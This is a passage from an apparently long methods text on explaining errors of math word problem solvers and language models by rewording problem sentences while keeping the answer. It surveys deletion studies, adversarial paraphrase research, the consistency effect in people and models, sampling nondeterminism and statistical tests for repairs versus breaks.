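It is unclear whether the third row shows results for dropped or reordered questions. Kumar and colleagues write that they dropped the question, but in the table caption they call this "question reordering". They probably dropped it, because both Seq2Seq figures are identical to those that Patel and colleagues report for removed questions.

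Kumar and colleagues consider most of these losses surprisingly small, but some are large. On MAWPS, GTS's accuracy fell 5.5 points when the question was removed and 27.1 points when the sentences were shuffled. Removing the question leaves nothing to solve, yet it lowered accuracy less than shuffling, which often leaves the problem solvable. The size of a drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much meaning an edit has destroyed.

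In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) deleted individual words, rather than whole questions, from the problems given to a Seq2Seq solver. On MAWPS, the solver's accuracy was 85.7% with the full text, 80.6% without verbs, 69.9% without nouns and 55.3% without either. With only the number markers left, it was 12.2%.

They then took problems that the solver got right and removed one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss reduced the solver's confidence least, until the answer was wrong. For half of the problems, they had to remove at least 68.1% of the words. One problem asked how many cards Emily has after her father gives her more, and also mentioned that Bruce has some apples. When only three number markers and the words "Bruce" and "apples" were left, the solver still added the right two numbers, with 99.5% confidence. When "Bruce" was removed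 too, it got the problem wrong with 94.4% confidence. Newcomb and Kalita acknowledge that such high confidence in almost everything makes their ranking of words less credible.

The first drawback of deleting a sentence to explain an error is that it can leave a problem with no correct answer. The first sentence of the berry problem states how much Audrey needs, so without it the solver has no 6 to put in its equation. Its output has to change, whether or not that sentence had misled it. Deleting the second sentence removes the 2 and the 3, with the same result.

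The opposite can happen when the question is deleted. In an example from Patel and colleagues, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The answer is 8 − 3 if the question is about how many pens Jack has now, and 5 + 3 if it is about Mary. Without the question, neither equation is more correct, but a solver that outputs 8 − 3 is still marked correct if the deleted question was about Jack. If the solver's equation was wrong before the deletion, this would look like a repair, even though the solver had only produced its usual equation for stories of that kind.

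Newcomb and Kalita's word-by-word deletions also started from problems the solver had answered correctly. They show which words the solver needs to keep answering correctly, and these aren't necessarily the words that mislead it when it is wrong. "Bruce" was essential in the shortened text, probably because it marked the apples as someone else's, but it hadn't misled the solver.

Deletion works when the sentence is irrelevant to the question. Removing Bruce and his apples from the full problem preserves the answer, because Emily still has the same number of cards. If a solver had wrongly added the apples and stopped doing so once they were gone, the deletion would have corrected its error. But every sentence in the berry problem is needed to answer the question.

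### Rewording every sentence in turn

A sweep avoids this by rewording each sentence instead of deleting it. The analyst rewords one sentence, restores it, moves on to the next, and then ranks the sentences by how far each edit moved the solver away from its error. Unlike tracing, a sweep includes the question.

Suppose a step-by-step solver like that of Jie and colleagues makes the same mistake in the problem about Audrey's berries, ranking 4 + 3 slightly above 4 − 3 after computing 6 − 2 = 4. The log ratio means the same as in the orchard problem. The numbers below are invented.

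| Sentence reworded | New wording | Log ratio | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.30 | |
| First | A berry cobbler takes 6 cartons of berries, and Audrey wants to make one. | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| Second | Audrey's kitchen already contains 2 cartons of strawberries and 3 of blueberries. | +0.12 | −0.18 |
| Third | How many cartons does Audrey still have to buy? | −0.10 | −0.40 |

All three rewordings keep the answer at 1, but only the third is a repair. These results would make the question the most likely cause of the error, although tracing had led to the second sentence. The two findings are compatible, since the solver mishandled the 3 in the second sentence but may have added it because of the "more" in the question. A sweep of the orchard problem would likewise have tested its third sentence.

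A sentence may still be the cause even if rewording it produces only a small shift, because the new wording may have kept the misleading phrase. Trying two or three rewordings of each sentence gives a fairer ranking, and for a three-sentence problem this takes only six to nine extra runs if the solver is deterministic. But the more edits the analyst tries, the more likely one is to fix the answer by chance, especially when the wrong step scores only slightly above the next-best one. The analyst therefore needs to test the top-ranked sentence with a new rewording that wasn't used in the ranking.

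A sweep can also miss an error that two sentences cause together. If "already has" and "how many more" each push the solver towards addition, it may still add when only one of them is removed. When no single edit repairs the answer but two of them produce large shifts, the analyst can reword both sentences at once. Ten sentences make 45 pairs, so in longer problems it makes sense to start with the pairs whose separate shifts were largest.

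## Writing a rewording that changes one thing and keeps the answer

Rewording a suspect sentence will probably change several things at once. If the solver then gets the problem right, any of those changes could be the reason. A few more rewordings can narrow down the possibilities, as long as none of them changes the problem's correct answer.

### What changed in the orchard sentence

In the original second sentence, planting another 35 pear trees makes "the number" the same as the apple trees. Jie and colleagues replaced it with a sentence in which the number of pear trees is 35 fewer than the apple trees. The table compares the two sentences on eight properties that a rewording can change.

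| Property | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Cue word | "another" (suggests addition) | "fewer" (suggests subtraction) |
| Direction | from the pear trees up to the apple trees | from the apple trees down to the pear trees |
| What is being counted | "the number" | the number of pear trees |
| Sentence structure | an action and its result | a comparison |
| Order | 35, pear trees, apple trees | pear trees, 35, apple trees |
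| Number format | digits | digits |
| Names and objects | pear trees, apple trees | the same |
| Length in English | 15 words | 12 words |

Six of the eight changed. The change in the direction of the relation is easy to overlook. The original has pear trees + 35 = apple trees, and the new sentence has apple trees − 35 = pear trees, which is already the form of the calculation.

The two properties that stayed the same can matter in other problems. If the program that replaces numbers with markers recognises only digits, writing "thirty-five" would remove 35 from the list of quantities, and the solver couldn't form 255 − 35.

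An analyst who uses a language model to write the rewordings can ask for one type of change at a time. Raiyan, Faiyaz and colleagues (2023) did this with two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Math Word Problem Solving by Generating Linguistic Variants of Problem Statements*, using separate prompts for new sentence structures, new names and objects, and added irrelevant numbers. They didn't need finer distinctions because their aim was to have a solver answer every version and take the most common equation. An analyst trying to explain an error needs a narrower request than "change the sentence structure", because the model could change the cue word, the direction and the order all at once.

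### Five rewordings that separate the explanations

The set below is an illustration and includes no results from any solver. To use it on Jie and colleagues' solver, an analyst would have to write the sentences in Chinese and check that they differ from each other in the same ways as the English ones do.

| | Rewording | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | There are 35 fewer pear trees than apple trees. | gives the relation directly, with a cue word for subtraction |
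| (b) | There are 35 more apple trees than pear trees. | gives the relation just as directly, with a cue word for addition |
| (c) | … makes the number of pear trees exactly the same … | only spells out "the number" |
| (d) | Putting in another 35 pear trees … | only replaces "Planting" (control rewording) |
| (e) | … how many rows can be planted? | only drops "in total" from the last sentence |

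Only part of the second sentence changes in (c) and (d), and it stays the same in (e). The correct answer is always 11. The next table gives the most likely explanation for some of the possible results.

| Repairs the error | Doesn't repair it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | (b), (c), (d), (e) | The solver follows the cue word or depends on the direction of the comparison. |
| (a), (b) | (c), (d), (e) | The solver can use the relation in either direction, but the planting misled it. |
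| (a), (b), (c) | (d), (e) | The solver didn't connect "the number" with the pear trees. |
| (e), with or without (a) | (d) | "In total" contributed to the error, so the second sentence isn't the only cause. |
| (d) and most of the others | | The two first steps were so close that almost any edit can reverse them. |

The comparison between (a) and (b) is the most informative. A solver that has only learned to subtract after "fewer" and add after "more" would get (a) right and (b) wrong. A solver that works out which group of trees is larger should get both right. Jie and colleagues tried only a sentence of type (a), so their result doesn't show which kind of solver they had.

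Even this pair doesn't isolate the cue word completely, because replacing "fewer" with "more" keeps the answer only if the edit also reverses the direction of the comparison. A sentence such as "Apple trees outnumber pear trees by 35" would help, because it has the direction of (b) but not the word "more". The cue word is the likelier cause if this sentence repairs the error and (b) doesn't, while the direction is the likelier cause if both fail.

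The second row of results also has two possible explanations. The planting may have misled the solver because it suggests addition, or because it is unclear whether it happens. An extra rewording could begin "If someone planted another 35 pear trees, the number would be …". This keeps the planting and the word "another" but makes clear that nobody has planted the trees yet. If this rewording fixes the error, the original problem was probably at fault, not the solver.

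The log ratio between addition and subtraction shows shifts that a count of repairs misses. A solver that follows cue words should move towards subtraction with (a) and towards addition with (b). The solver was already adding, so (b) can't change its answer but should still raise the log ratio.

### Why "more" and "fewer" might matter

Psychologists have compared pairs like (a) and (b) since the 1980s. In 1987, Lewis and Mayer gave undergraduates problems like this one: gas costs $1.12 a gallon at Shell, which is 5 cents less than at Texaco, so how much do 3 gallons cost at Texaco? "Less" suggests subtraction, but the Texaco price is 1.12 + 0.05 = $1.17, and 3 gallons cost $3.51. Such wording is called inconsistent because the cue word suggests the wrong operation. The consistent version is worded "gas at Texaco costs 5 cents more than at Shell."

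A reversal error is using the operation that the cue word suggests when the problem needs the opposite one. In *Computational requirement and the misunderstanding of language inconsistent word problems*, Bestgen (2009) reports that 13% of Lewis and Mayer's undergraduates made reversal errors on inconsistent problems, compared with less than 1% on consistent ones. This difference is called the consistency effect. In the orchard set, (a) is consistent and (b) is inconsistent.

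Lewis and Mayer proposed that people prefer a sentence that describes the unknown quantity in terms of the known one. When a sentence does the reverse, people have to turn it round and sometimes make a mistake. Another explanation is that some people go straight from the numbers and cue words to a calculation, without working out the situation. In their review *Word problems*, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) call this direct translation and contrast it with building a mental model of the problem.

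Eye-tracking and memory studies by Hegarty and colleagues, which Bestgen summarises, support the second explanation for people who make many reversal errors. Compared with successful solvers, these people looked longer at the numbers and keywords and less at the background information. When they recalled the problem later, they more often remembered the keyword but reversed the relation, for instance remembering "less" but attaching it to the wrong shop.

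The effect also depends on which cue word the problem uses. Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009), in *The consistency effect depends on markedness*, compared the 20 most and 20 least successful solvers among 60 Dutch-speaking children aged 10 to 12. The less successful children made more errors on inconsistent problems when the cue was "less than". When it was "more than", they spent longer rereading the inconsistent problems but didn't make significantly more errors. Sentence (b) is inconsistent and uses "more", so it would be the easier kind of inconsistent problem for these children. A solver might get it right and still fail on a harder one, such as a problem where an orchard has 255 apple trees, "35 fewer than the pear trees", and the correct answer is 290 pear trees.

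The question can also affect how people understand the comparison. Bestgen had 101 psychology students solve problems in their heads. In one, a book of chemistry formulas had 32 pages, 9 fewer than the mathematics one. The question asked either for the pages in one mathematics book or for the pages in three chemistry and two mathematics books. The students made 4 reversal errors on problems with the simple question and 17 on problems with the longer one, although the comparison sentence was the same. A solver doesn't run short of attention as a student might, but the question can still affect how it represents the comparison, so the orchard set includes (e).

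Later studies have found the consistency effect again, though not always as strongly. In *Operation-Specific Lexical Consistency Effect in Fronto-Insular-Parietal Network During Word Problem Solving* (2021), 34 adults got 5.6% of inconsistent problems wrong and 2.2% of consistent ones. In *Strategy Profiles in Solving Algebra Word Problems* (2026), Chinese students from seventh grade to college did better on consistent problems at every level. Seventh and eighth graders made more reversal errors on inconsistent problems than eleventh graders and college students did. The effect therefore isn't limited to speakers of European languages, which matters here because Math23k is in Chinese.

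Verbs can also be cue words. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance on arithmetic word problems* (2020) gives the example of a man who spent 74 euros and has 23 left. "Spent" suggests subtraction, but finding how much he had at first requires addition. The original orchard sentence has the opposite mismatch, because "planting another" suggests addition but the problem requires subtraction.

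The orchard set has a weakness because the correct first step is always subtraction. A solver that subtracted whenever a problem contained a direct comparison would get both (a) and (b) right. The 48 German problems in *The Mathematics Anxiety-Complexity Effect in Word Problems* (2026) avoid this by including addition and subtraction, each with consistent and inconsistent cue words, so the cue word alone doesn't determine the operation. To rule out a general bias toward subtraction, an analyst would also need orchard problems that require addition.

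### The consistency effect in language models

Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested twelve language models for the same effect in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*. Their program first chose the quantities and the relations between them, then filled in handwritten sentence templates. In one example, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18 more, and Natalie has 16 fewer desks than Avery. The answer is (15 + 18) − 16 = 17. In the inconsistent version, the last sentence would read "Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie." Only the comparison sentence changed within each of the 500 pairs, so a difference in accuracy had to come from its wording.

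The researchers had all twelve models write a chain of thought and eleven of them also answer directly, which gave 23 comparisons. Accuracy was lower on the inconsistent problems in all 23, and the difference was statistically significant in 20. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Direct: consistent | Direct: inconsistent | Chain of thought: consistent | Chain of thought: inconsistent |
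|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | 16.4 | 11.8 | 67.0 | 28.6 |
| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 16.4 | 14.8 | 82.8 | 61.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.4 | 21.8 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.2 | 22.8 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | not tested | 90.4 | 72.4 |

Writing out the steps made these models more accurate but widened the gap for ten of the eleven tested both ways, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of the reason is that a model that gets only 16% of the consistent problems right has little accuracy to lose. But low scores don't explain everything, because the share of correct answers that LLaMA2 13B Chat lost also rose, from 28% when it answered directly to 57% with a chain of thought.

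Opedal and colleagues think the training data is the most plausible cause. They examined problems from MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP and found 15 consistent comparisons and only 3 inconsistent ones. These numbers are small, and nobody outside the companies that built the models knows exactly what they were trained on. An analyst can check this directly for a solver with a known training set. If "fewer" nearly always goes with subtraction in the Math23k training problems, a solver could learn to subtract whenever it sees the word instead of working out the relation.

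In a second test from the same study, Opedal and colleagues paired comparison problems with problems that used the same calculations but described people giving, receiving or buying things. Most models did better on the event problems. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, got 99.2% of them right and 91.4% of the comparisons. The orchard rewording replaced an event, planting trees, with a comparison, which should have made the problem harder if that difference were all that mattered. But the events in the study could be followed forwards, as when Alice gives Bob 3 apples, whereas the orchard problem requires the reader to undo the planting. The need to work backwards, rather than the presence of an event, may have misled the solver.

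These models are now several generations old. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of cognitive bias, and suggests that the models may recognise the questions. The tests were not comparison problems like these, so the current size of the consistency effect is uncertain. An analyst working with a recent model should write a new pair of problems, as Opedal and colleagues did, rather than reuse the ones about gas stations.

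### Checking that the answer is unchanged

The safest check is to derive the expression again from the reworded text, without looking at the original. Letters are safer here than numbers, which can match by coincidence. Let $A$ be the number of apple trees, $p$ the number of pear trees, $d$ the difference and $r$ the number of trees in a row. Sentence (a) gives $p = A - d$, (b) gives $A = p + d$, and (c) and (d) give $p + d = A$. In every case the number of rows is

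$$\frac{p}{r} = \frac{A-d}{r} = \frac{255-35}{20} = 11.$$

A mistake in the rewording can produce a false repair. Suppose the analyst accidentally writes "35 fewer apple trees than pear trees." There are now 290 pear trees, and the correct answer is 14.5. If "fewer" leads the solver to subtract, it will give 11, which matches the old answer key. The analyst would record a repair, although the solver's equation is wrong for the new text. The consistency effect makes it easy for an analyst to reverse the comparison this way.

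It therefore helps to have one group of people solve the new version and another group solve the original. Each person should see only one version and write down their calculation as well as the answer. In the orchard problem, the group solving the original would also show how many people treat the 35 trees as already planted and divide 255 by 20.

A few of these people may add instead of subtracting when they read an inconsistent sentence like (b), even if the sentence is clear. This is an ordinary reversal error and no reason to discard the rewording. If people give several different answers, or say they can't tell what the sentence means, the wording is more likely at fault.

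If an edit is supposed to change one particular property, the analyst needs to check that property as well as the answer. Opedal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct grammatical errors, such as "watchs", in their template-generated problems. The model sometimes turned an inconsistent comparison into an equivalent consistent one. In the orchard set, this would turn (b) into (a). The answer would still be 11, but the analyst would be testing the same sentence twice. Opedal and colleagues discarded any problem in which the relational words or the number of sentences had changed. They then read 100 pairs by hand and found no errors, which makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of all the pairs were faulty.

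### Kumar and colleagues' automatic paraphrases

Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*, used automatic checks on a much larger scale while looking for rewordings that keep the answer but make a solver go wrong. They tested Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree on MAWPS and ASDiv-A, using only each solver's input text and output equation.

The first method moved the question to the beginning. For example, "How many books do they have together" came first, followed by "given that" and the facts about Tim's and Mike's books. The program also replaced pronouns with names where necessary. It kept the facts in their original order, because changing the order of events can change the calculation.

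In the second method, a language model wrote seven paraphrases of each sentence, and a filter checked that every number still belonged to the same person and object. If Mike has 7 books, "There are 7 books in Mike's possession" passes, but a sentence that gives the 7 books to Tim does not. The program then combined the remaining versions of all the sentences and tried the combinations until the solver's equation changed. The table gives each solver's accuracy in percent.

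| Test problems | MAWPS: Seq2Seq | MAWPS: GTS | MAWPS: Graph2Tree | ASDiv-A: Seq2Seq | ASDiv-A: GTS | ASDiv-A: Graph2Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 54.5 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Question first | 18.2 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 33.5 |
| Paraphrased | 10.5 | 22.7 | 25.5 | 13.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 42.5 percentage points when the question came first and 51 points when the sentences were paraphrased. The two averages measure different things, because the first method makes one fixed edit to each problem, while the second searches for a version that the solver gets wrong. A problem of three sentences, each with seven paraphrases and the original, has up to 8³ = 512 versions, and the search needs to find only one that the solver gets wrong. The 51 points are therefore a worst case, and an average paraphrase would lower accuracy less.

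Solvers that used BERT vectors, as Jie and colleagues' solver does, were less sensitive to rewording. With these vectors, Graph2Tree's accuracy on MAWPS was 65.6% when the question came first and 45.5% on paraphrases. Training on reworded problems also helped, giving accuracies of 54.9% and 42.3%, respectively. In both cases, accuracy remained lower on the paraphrases.

Three people then rated each reworded problem. They judged that 85.7% of those from MAWPS and 86.2% of those from ASDiv-A still led to the same equation as the original. About one in seven rewordings therefore didn't preserve the answer, even though the average rating for similarity of meaning was 0.88 or 0.89 out of 1. Kumar and colleagues removed the faulty problems by hand, but they don't make clear whether they measured accuracy before or after doing so. If they measured it before, faulty problems might account for roughly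 8 of the 58 points that Graph2Tree lost on the MAWPS paraphrases, which would still leave a drop of about 50 points.

The rejected paraphrases show which errors the filter can't catch. In one problem, a trivia team has 10 members, 2 don't turn up, and each of the others scores 3 points. The paraphrase reads "3 points were scored if each member showed up". The 3 still refers to points, but it is now the whole team's score instead of each member's. Checking that each number keeps its object therefore can't establish that the relation between the numbers is the same. In another paraphrase, 5 carnations became just "5".

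Even the accepted examples need care. In one, a teacher with 7 worksheets grades 3 and then receives another 4, which leaves 7 − 3 + 4 = 8. The solver gave 7 + 3 − 4 for the original wording, so it was already wrong and no rewording could break it. A changed equation counts as a break only if the original equation was correct, and as a repair only if it was wrong. The paraphrase is also hard to follow, with the sentence "3 would be graded if she graded it".

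### Protecting the words that carry the mathematics

Swapping single words gives an analyst more control than paraphrasing whole sentences. In *MathAttack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a program to find the people, numbers, times and places in each problem and keep them unchanged. The program then hid each of the other words in turn to find which one the model's correct answer depended on most, and tried synonyms for that word. The researchers checked the results by hand and counted any edit that changed the mathematics as a failure.

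On 307 of the easier GSM8K problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 49.5%, or from 88.3% to 70.7% with four worked examples in the prompt. In one problem about the hobbies of 50 students, changing "A class" to "A group" changed the answer from the correct 25 to 40. The program had searched for a harmful word, so most swaps of this kind are probably harmless. But the orchard set still needs a control like (d), because a word with no bearing on the calculation can change the result.

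Freezing numbers and the names of people and places doesn't protect every word that affects the answer. A program that picks replacements by how well they fit the sentence could easily change "fewer" to "more", or swap "apple" and "pear". For the orchard problem, an analyst would also have to freeze both kinds of tree and every cue word except the one under test.

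## Measuring whether the rewording made a difference

An analyst can measure the effect of a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged in three ways. The simplest is to run the solver once on each wording and see whether its answer changes. Another is to compare the scores of the right and wrong steps before and after the edit, as Jie and colleagues did with the orchard problem. The third is to run the solver many times on each wording and compare how often it gets the problem wrong.

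| Measure | What the analyst compares | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Change of answer | one answer to each wording | a quick check of a deterministic solver |
| Score gap | the log ratio of the wrong step to the right one | a deterministic solver with visible scores |
| Error rate | the share of wrong answers in repeated runs | a language model that samples its output |

### Matching the measure to the solver

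Whether the answer changes depends partly on how close the solver was to the right answer before the rewording. If the log ratio in the orchard problem had started at 0.5 instead of 0.092, the same shift of 0.186 would have left the equation wrong, and an analyst who looked only at the answer would have recorded no effect. The score gap shows the shift in both cases, so it is the better measure for a solver like this one.

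A deterministic solver gives the same scores on every run, so the analyst needs a batch of control rewordings to judge whether a shift is unusually large. Suppose there are 19 controls, and the edit to the suspect sentence produces a larger shift than any of them. If that edit were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift, compared with 1 in 2 if there were only one control. A 1 in 20 chance meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

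Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities they compute. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore solve a problem in one run and fail in the next, which makes the error rate the natural measure. An analyst could also compare the probabilities of "+" and "−" where the model writes the operation, but the comparison is fair only if the preceding text is identical, and two chains of thought rarely match for long. The score gap is more practical for a model that answers directly, provided the analyst can see the token probabilities.

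### Temperature zero and other settings

A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so one run of each wording may not be enough. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different responses.

The differences arise because computers round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many prompts the computer processes in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the solutions a model produced when it processed GSM8K problems one at a time and in batches of 32. At least one token differed in 53.8% of the solutions, and training the model to make more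 decisive choices reduced this only to 38.1%. Changing the type or number of graphics processors can also alter the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Batching can change a token choice only when the top two tokens have close scores. In another test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, on a small Qwen2.5 model, batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, and in all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the same prompts alone a second time, no token choices changed. If a language model's error comes from a near tie, as the orchard error did, the other prompts on the server might reverse it without any edit to the problem.

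A model's text can change without changing its answer. *One Call Ahead* (2026) compared several ways of speeding up a model's output on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The text differed on 5 questions in one comparison and 13 in another, but the same questions were right and wrong each time. Longer tasks leave more room for small differences to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 programming tasks ten times each. Even at temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. A short word problem probably behaves more like the GSM8K questions.

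Even if temperature zero gave perfectly repeatable answers, it could exaggerate or hide the effect of an edit. Suppose a model answers with a single token and has only two options. If a rewording raises the probability of the right answer from 49% to 51%, the model goes from always wrong to always right at temperature zero. If another rewording raises it from 5% to 45%, the model's answer stays wrong. *GYROval* quotes a warning from Miller against evaluating models at temperature zero, partly because it can increase the variance of the results, which tripled in a true/false example.

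Some models also behave unusually at temperature zero. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy decoding changed the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model by 12 to 18 points compared with sampling, because the model got stuck in endless repetitions. A rewording that fixes the answer at temperature zero might therefore only have avoided a loop. It is safer to measure the error rate at the temperature people normally use for the model.

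The analyst also needs to give the model enough tokens to finish its solution. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different output limits. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the solutions were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% were cut off and accuracy was 93.18%. Under the tighter limit, a rewording that led to a shorter solution could seem to fix the model's error only because the solution now fit within the limit.

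The program that finds the final answer in the model's text can cause a similar mistake. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved solutions and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. If a rewording makes the model phrase its conclusion differently, a rule may find the answer in only one version. Reading a few responses to each wording would usually reveal this. The software that runs the model should also stay the same. Verma cites a study in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs.

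### The CHIVE protocol

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measure error rates with a largely automatic procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It searches ordinary conversations with a language model for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. Most of the conversations are not about mathematics, but the procedure would work equally well for word problems.

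The model under study first gives 30 responses to each prompt at temperature 1. Another language model, the investigator, reads them and picks an unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question to check whether a single response shows that behaviour. The question then stays fixed, so the investigator can't redefine the error after seeing which edits seem to work.

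The investigator then tries 10 to 15 edits. For each edit, the model under study gives 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question about each response. The final report includes the explanations the edits refuted as well as the one they supported, with the rates before and after each edit. This lets readers see how many attempts it took to find one that worked.

In one case, the programming function `randomNum(max, min)` picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, its first input, then adds its second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B described the range as 2 to 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

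Renaming the inputs doesn't change what the function does, so it is the programming equivalent of rewording a problem without changing its answer. The investigator also tried "upper" and "lower", which still produced the error, and "multiplier" and "offset", which suppressed it. The first pair works as a control because it shows that new names don't help if they still suggest a range.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results to build a collection of edits with known effects. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. They left out edits in between.

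They also apply two filters that would be useful for word problems. The first removes edits that changed several things at once, and would have excluded the orchard rewording. The second filter tests whether the effect depends on the exact wording of the edit. An agent receives a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", writes its own version and checks whether the result is the same. Each filter keeps about 90% of the cases. For Gemma, 1,294 of 1,637 passed both.

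The protocol has two weaknesses for this purpose. The rate before the edit comes from the same 30 responses in which the investigator noticed the behaviour, so it is probably a little too high. A new set of responses to the original prompt would correct this. The 50-point threshold also excludes repairs of less frequent errors, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gets a problem wrong 40% of the time, a rewording that eliminates the error lowers the rate by only 40 points.

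### What 30 runs can show

Suppose a model gets the original wording of a problem wrong in 18 of 30 runs and the new wording wrong in 12 of 30. The error rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, but chance could account for some or all of the difference. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repetitions of the whole comparison, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.126.$$

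A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way:

$$0.20 \pm 1.96 \times 0.126 \approx -0.05 \text{ to } 0.45.$$

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 5-point increase in the error rate to a 45-point drop. This is too uncertain to call the rewording a success, even though it removed a third of the errors in the sample. The analyst would need about 95 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the error rate from 60% to 40%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before an experiment.

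Renaming the inputs in CHIVE clearly reduced errors, from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. That is a drop of 83 percentage points, and an interval method suited to rates near 0% or 100% gives a range of about 62 to 92 points. With 30 responses on each side, an edit with no effect would reach the 50-point threshold less than once in a thousand times.

The 15-point limit is less reliable. If an edit really lowered the error rate from 60% to 40%, the measured drop would still be 15 points or less about a third of the time. An "ineffective" edit in CHIVE therefore lacks a large effect but may still have a modest one. An analyst who uses such a result to rule out an explanation should run that edit more times than the others.

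### Trying several rewordings and choosing failures

Suppose any rewording has a 20% chance of repairing an error, regardless of what it changes. The probability of at least one repair in five independent attempts is then

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

By luck alone, the analyst would have a successful rewording to report two times out of three, so the number of failed attempts matters as much as the successful one. After a repair, the analyst can write two more rewordings that remove the same supposed cause in different words. If each independently has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, both would do so only 4% of the time.

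The chance of a lucky repair differs greatly between problems, so an average over many problems is a poor guide to any one of them. For example, in results from Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved others. An analyst therefore needs to estimate the chance for the specific problem, by running the original wording repeatedly on a sampled model or by trying control rewordings on a deterministic solver.

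Even a single attempt can mislead if the analyst picked the problem because the model failed it. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of all runs. The analyst sees one of the failures, rewords a sentence and runs the model again. Even if the edit does nothing, the new run has a 50% chance of being right, the same as a rerun with the original wording.

To avoid this, the analyst can use the first failure only to choose the problem, then discard it and collect new runs of both wordings. If the solver gets the original wrong in 15 of 30 new runs, a single correct answer to the reworded version is weak evidence that the rewording helped.

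### Comparing repairs with breaks

The same thing happens on a larger scale when an analyst collects every problem that a model got wrong. If a model always solves 900 of 1,000 problems and solves each of the other 100 half the time, it will get about 50 wrong in the first run. If it tries those 50 again without any edits, it will get about 25 right. An analyst who had reworded the problems before the second run might credit the rewording for those 25.

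If the model ran on all 1,000 problems again with nothing changed, it would also fail about 25 that it solved the first time, and these new failures would balance the repairs. The analyst can see this only by applying the same kind of edit to the correctly solved problems too.

McNemar's test compares the two counts. If $R$ is the number of repairs and $B$ the number of breaks, then

$$z = \frac{R - B}{\sqrt{R + B}}.$$

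Values of $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level. With 30 repairs and 12 breaks, $z = 18/\sqrt{42} \approx 2.8$, and an edit with no effect would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. With 30 repairs and 28 breaks, $z$ is about 0.3. An analyst who reworded only the failures would see 30 repairs in both cases.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, edits problems at five levels of severity and reports a "collapse point", the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the originals. For a model that starts at 90%, the threshold is 72%. Because the threshold depends on the starting accuracy, it allows a fair comparison between strong and weak models. But overall accuracy shows only the difference between the number of problems an edit repairs and the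 number it breaks, so if an edit repairs five problems and breaks five others, accuracy stays the same and the effect is invisible.

When the model samples its answers, running each problem only once makes the comparison much noisier. In *One Call Ahead*, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions of a small model on GSM8K was 1.7 points wide at temperature zero and 4.0 points wide at temperature 1. Running each problem several times under both wordings would narrow the interval. The analyst can then calculate the change in error rate for each problem and average the changes, instead of classifying every problem as a repair, a break or neither.

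### Statistical re-analyses of GSM-Symbolic

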